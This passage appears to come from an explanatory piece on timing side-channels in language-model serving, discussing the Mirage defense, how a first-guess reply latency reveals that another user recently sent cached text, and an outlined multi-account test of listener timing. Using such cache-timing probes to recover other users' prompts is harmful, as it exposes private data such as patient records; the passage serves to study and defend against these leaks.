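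The difference is clearest on the first guess. In a test of Mirage on another model, a visitor sent a cached sensitive prompt for the first time. The reply started after 150 ms, compared with 417 ms when the researchers delayed every such reply. The visitor can take the 267 ms gap as a sign that someone else recently sent the text. Yan and Zhang accept this risk because one guess is very unlikely to reveal an unknown password. The tradeoff is much worse when the attacker already has the full text, such as a patient record that two doctors both use.

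Mirage also has a setting that delays the first guess. The delay would hide the probe's own speed, but the GPU would still finish its work early and move on to the next request. Listeners could probably detect that, unless Mirage delayed them too. Neither paper cites the other, and nobody has published the combined test. To run it, testers could plant a long text from one account, send one probe from a second and time listeners from several others. They would repeat the test with fresh text instead of the probe, and with the delay on and off.
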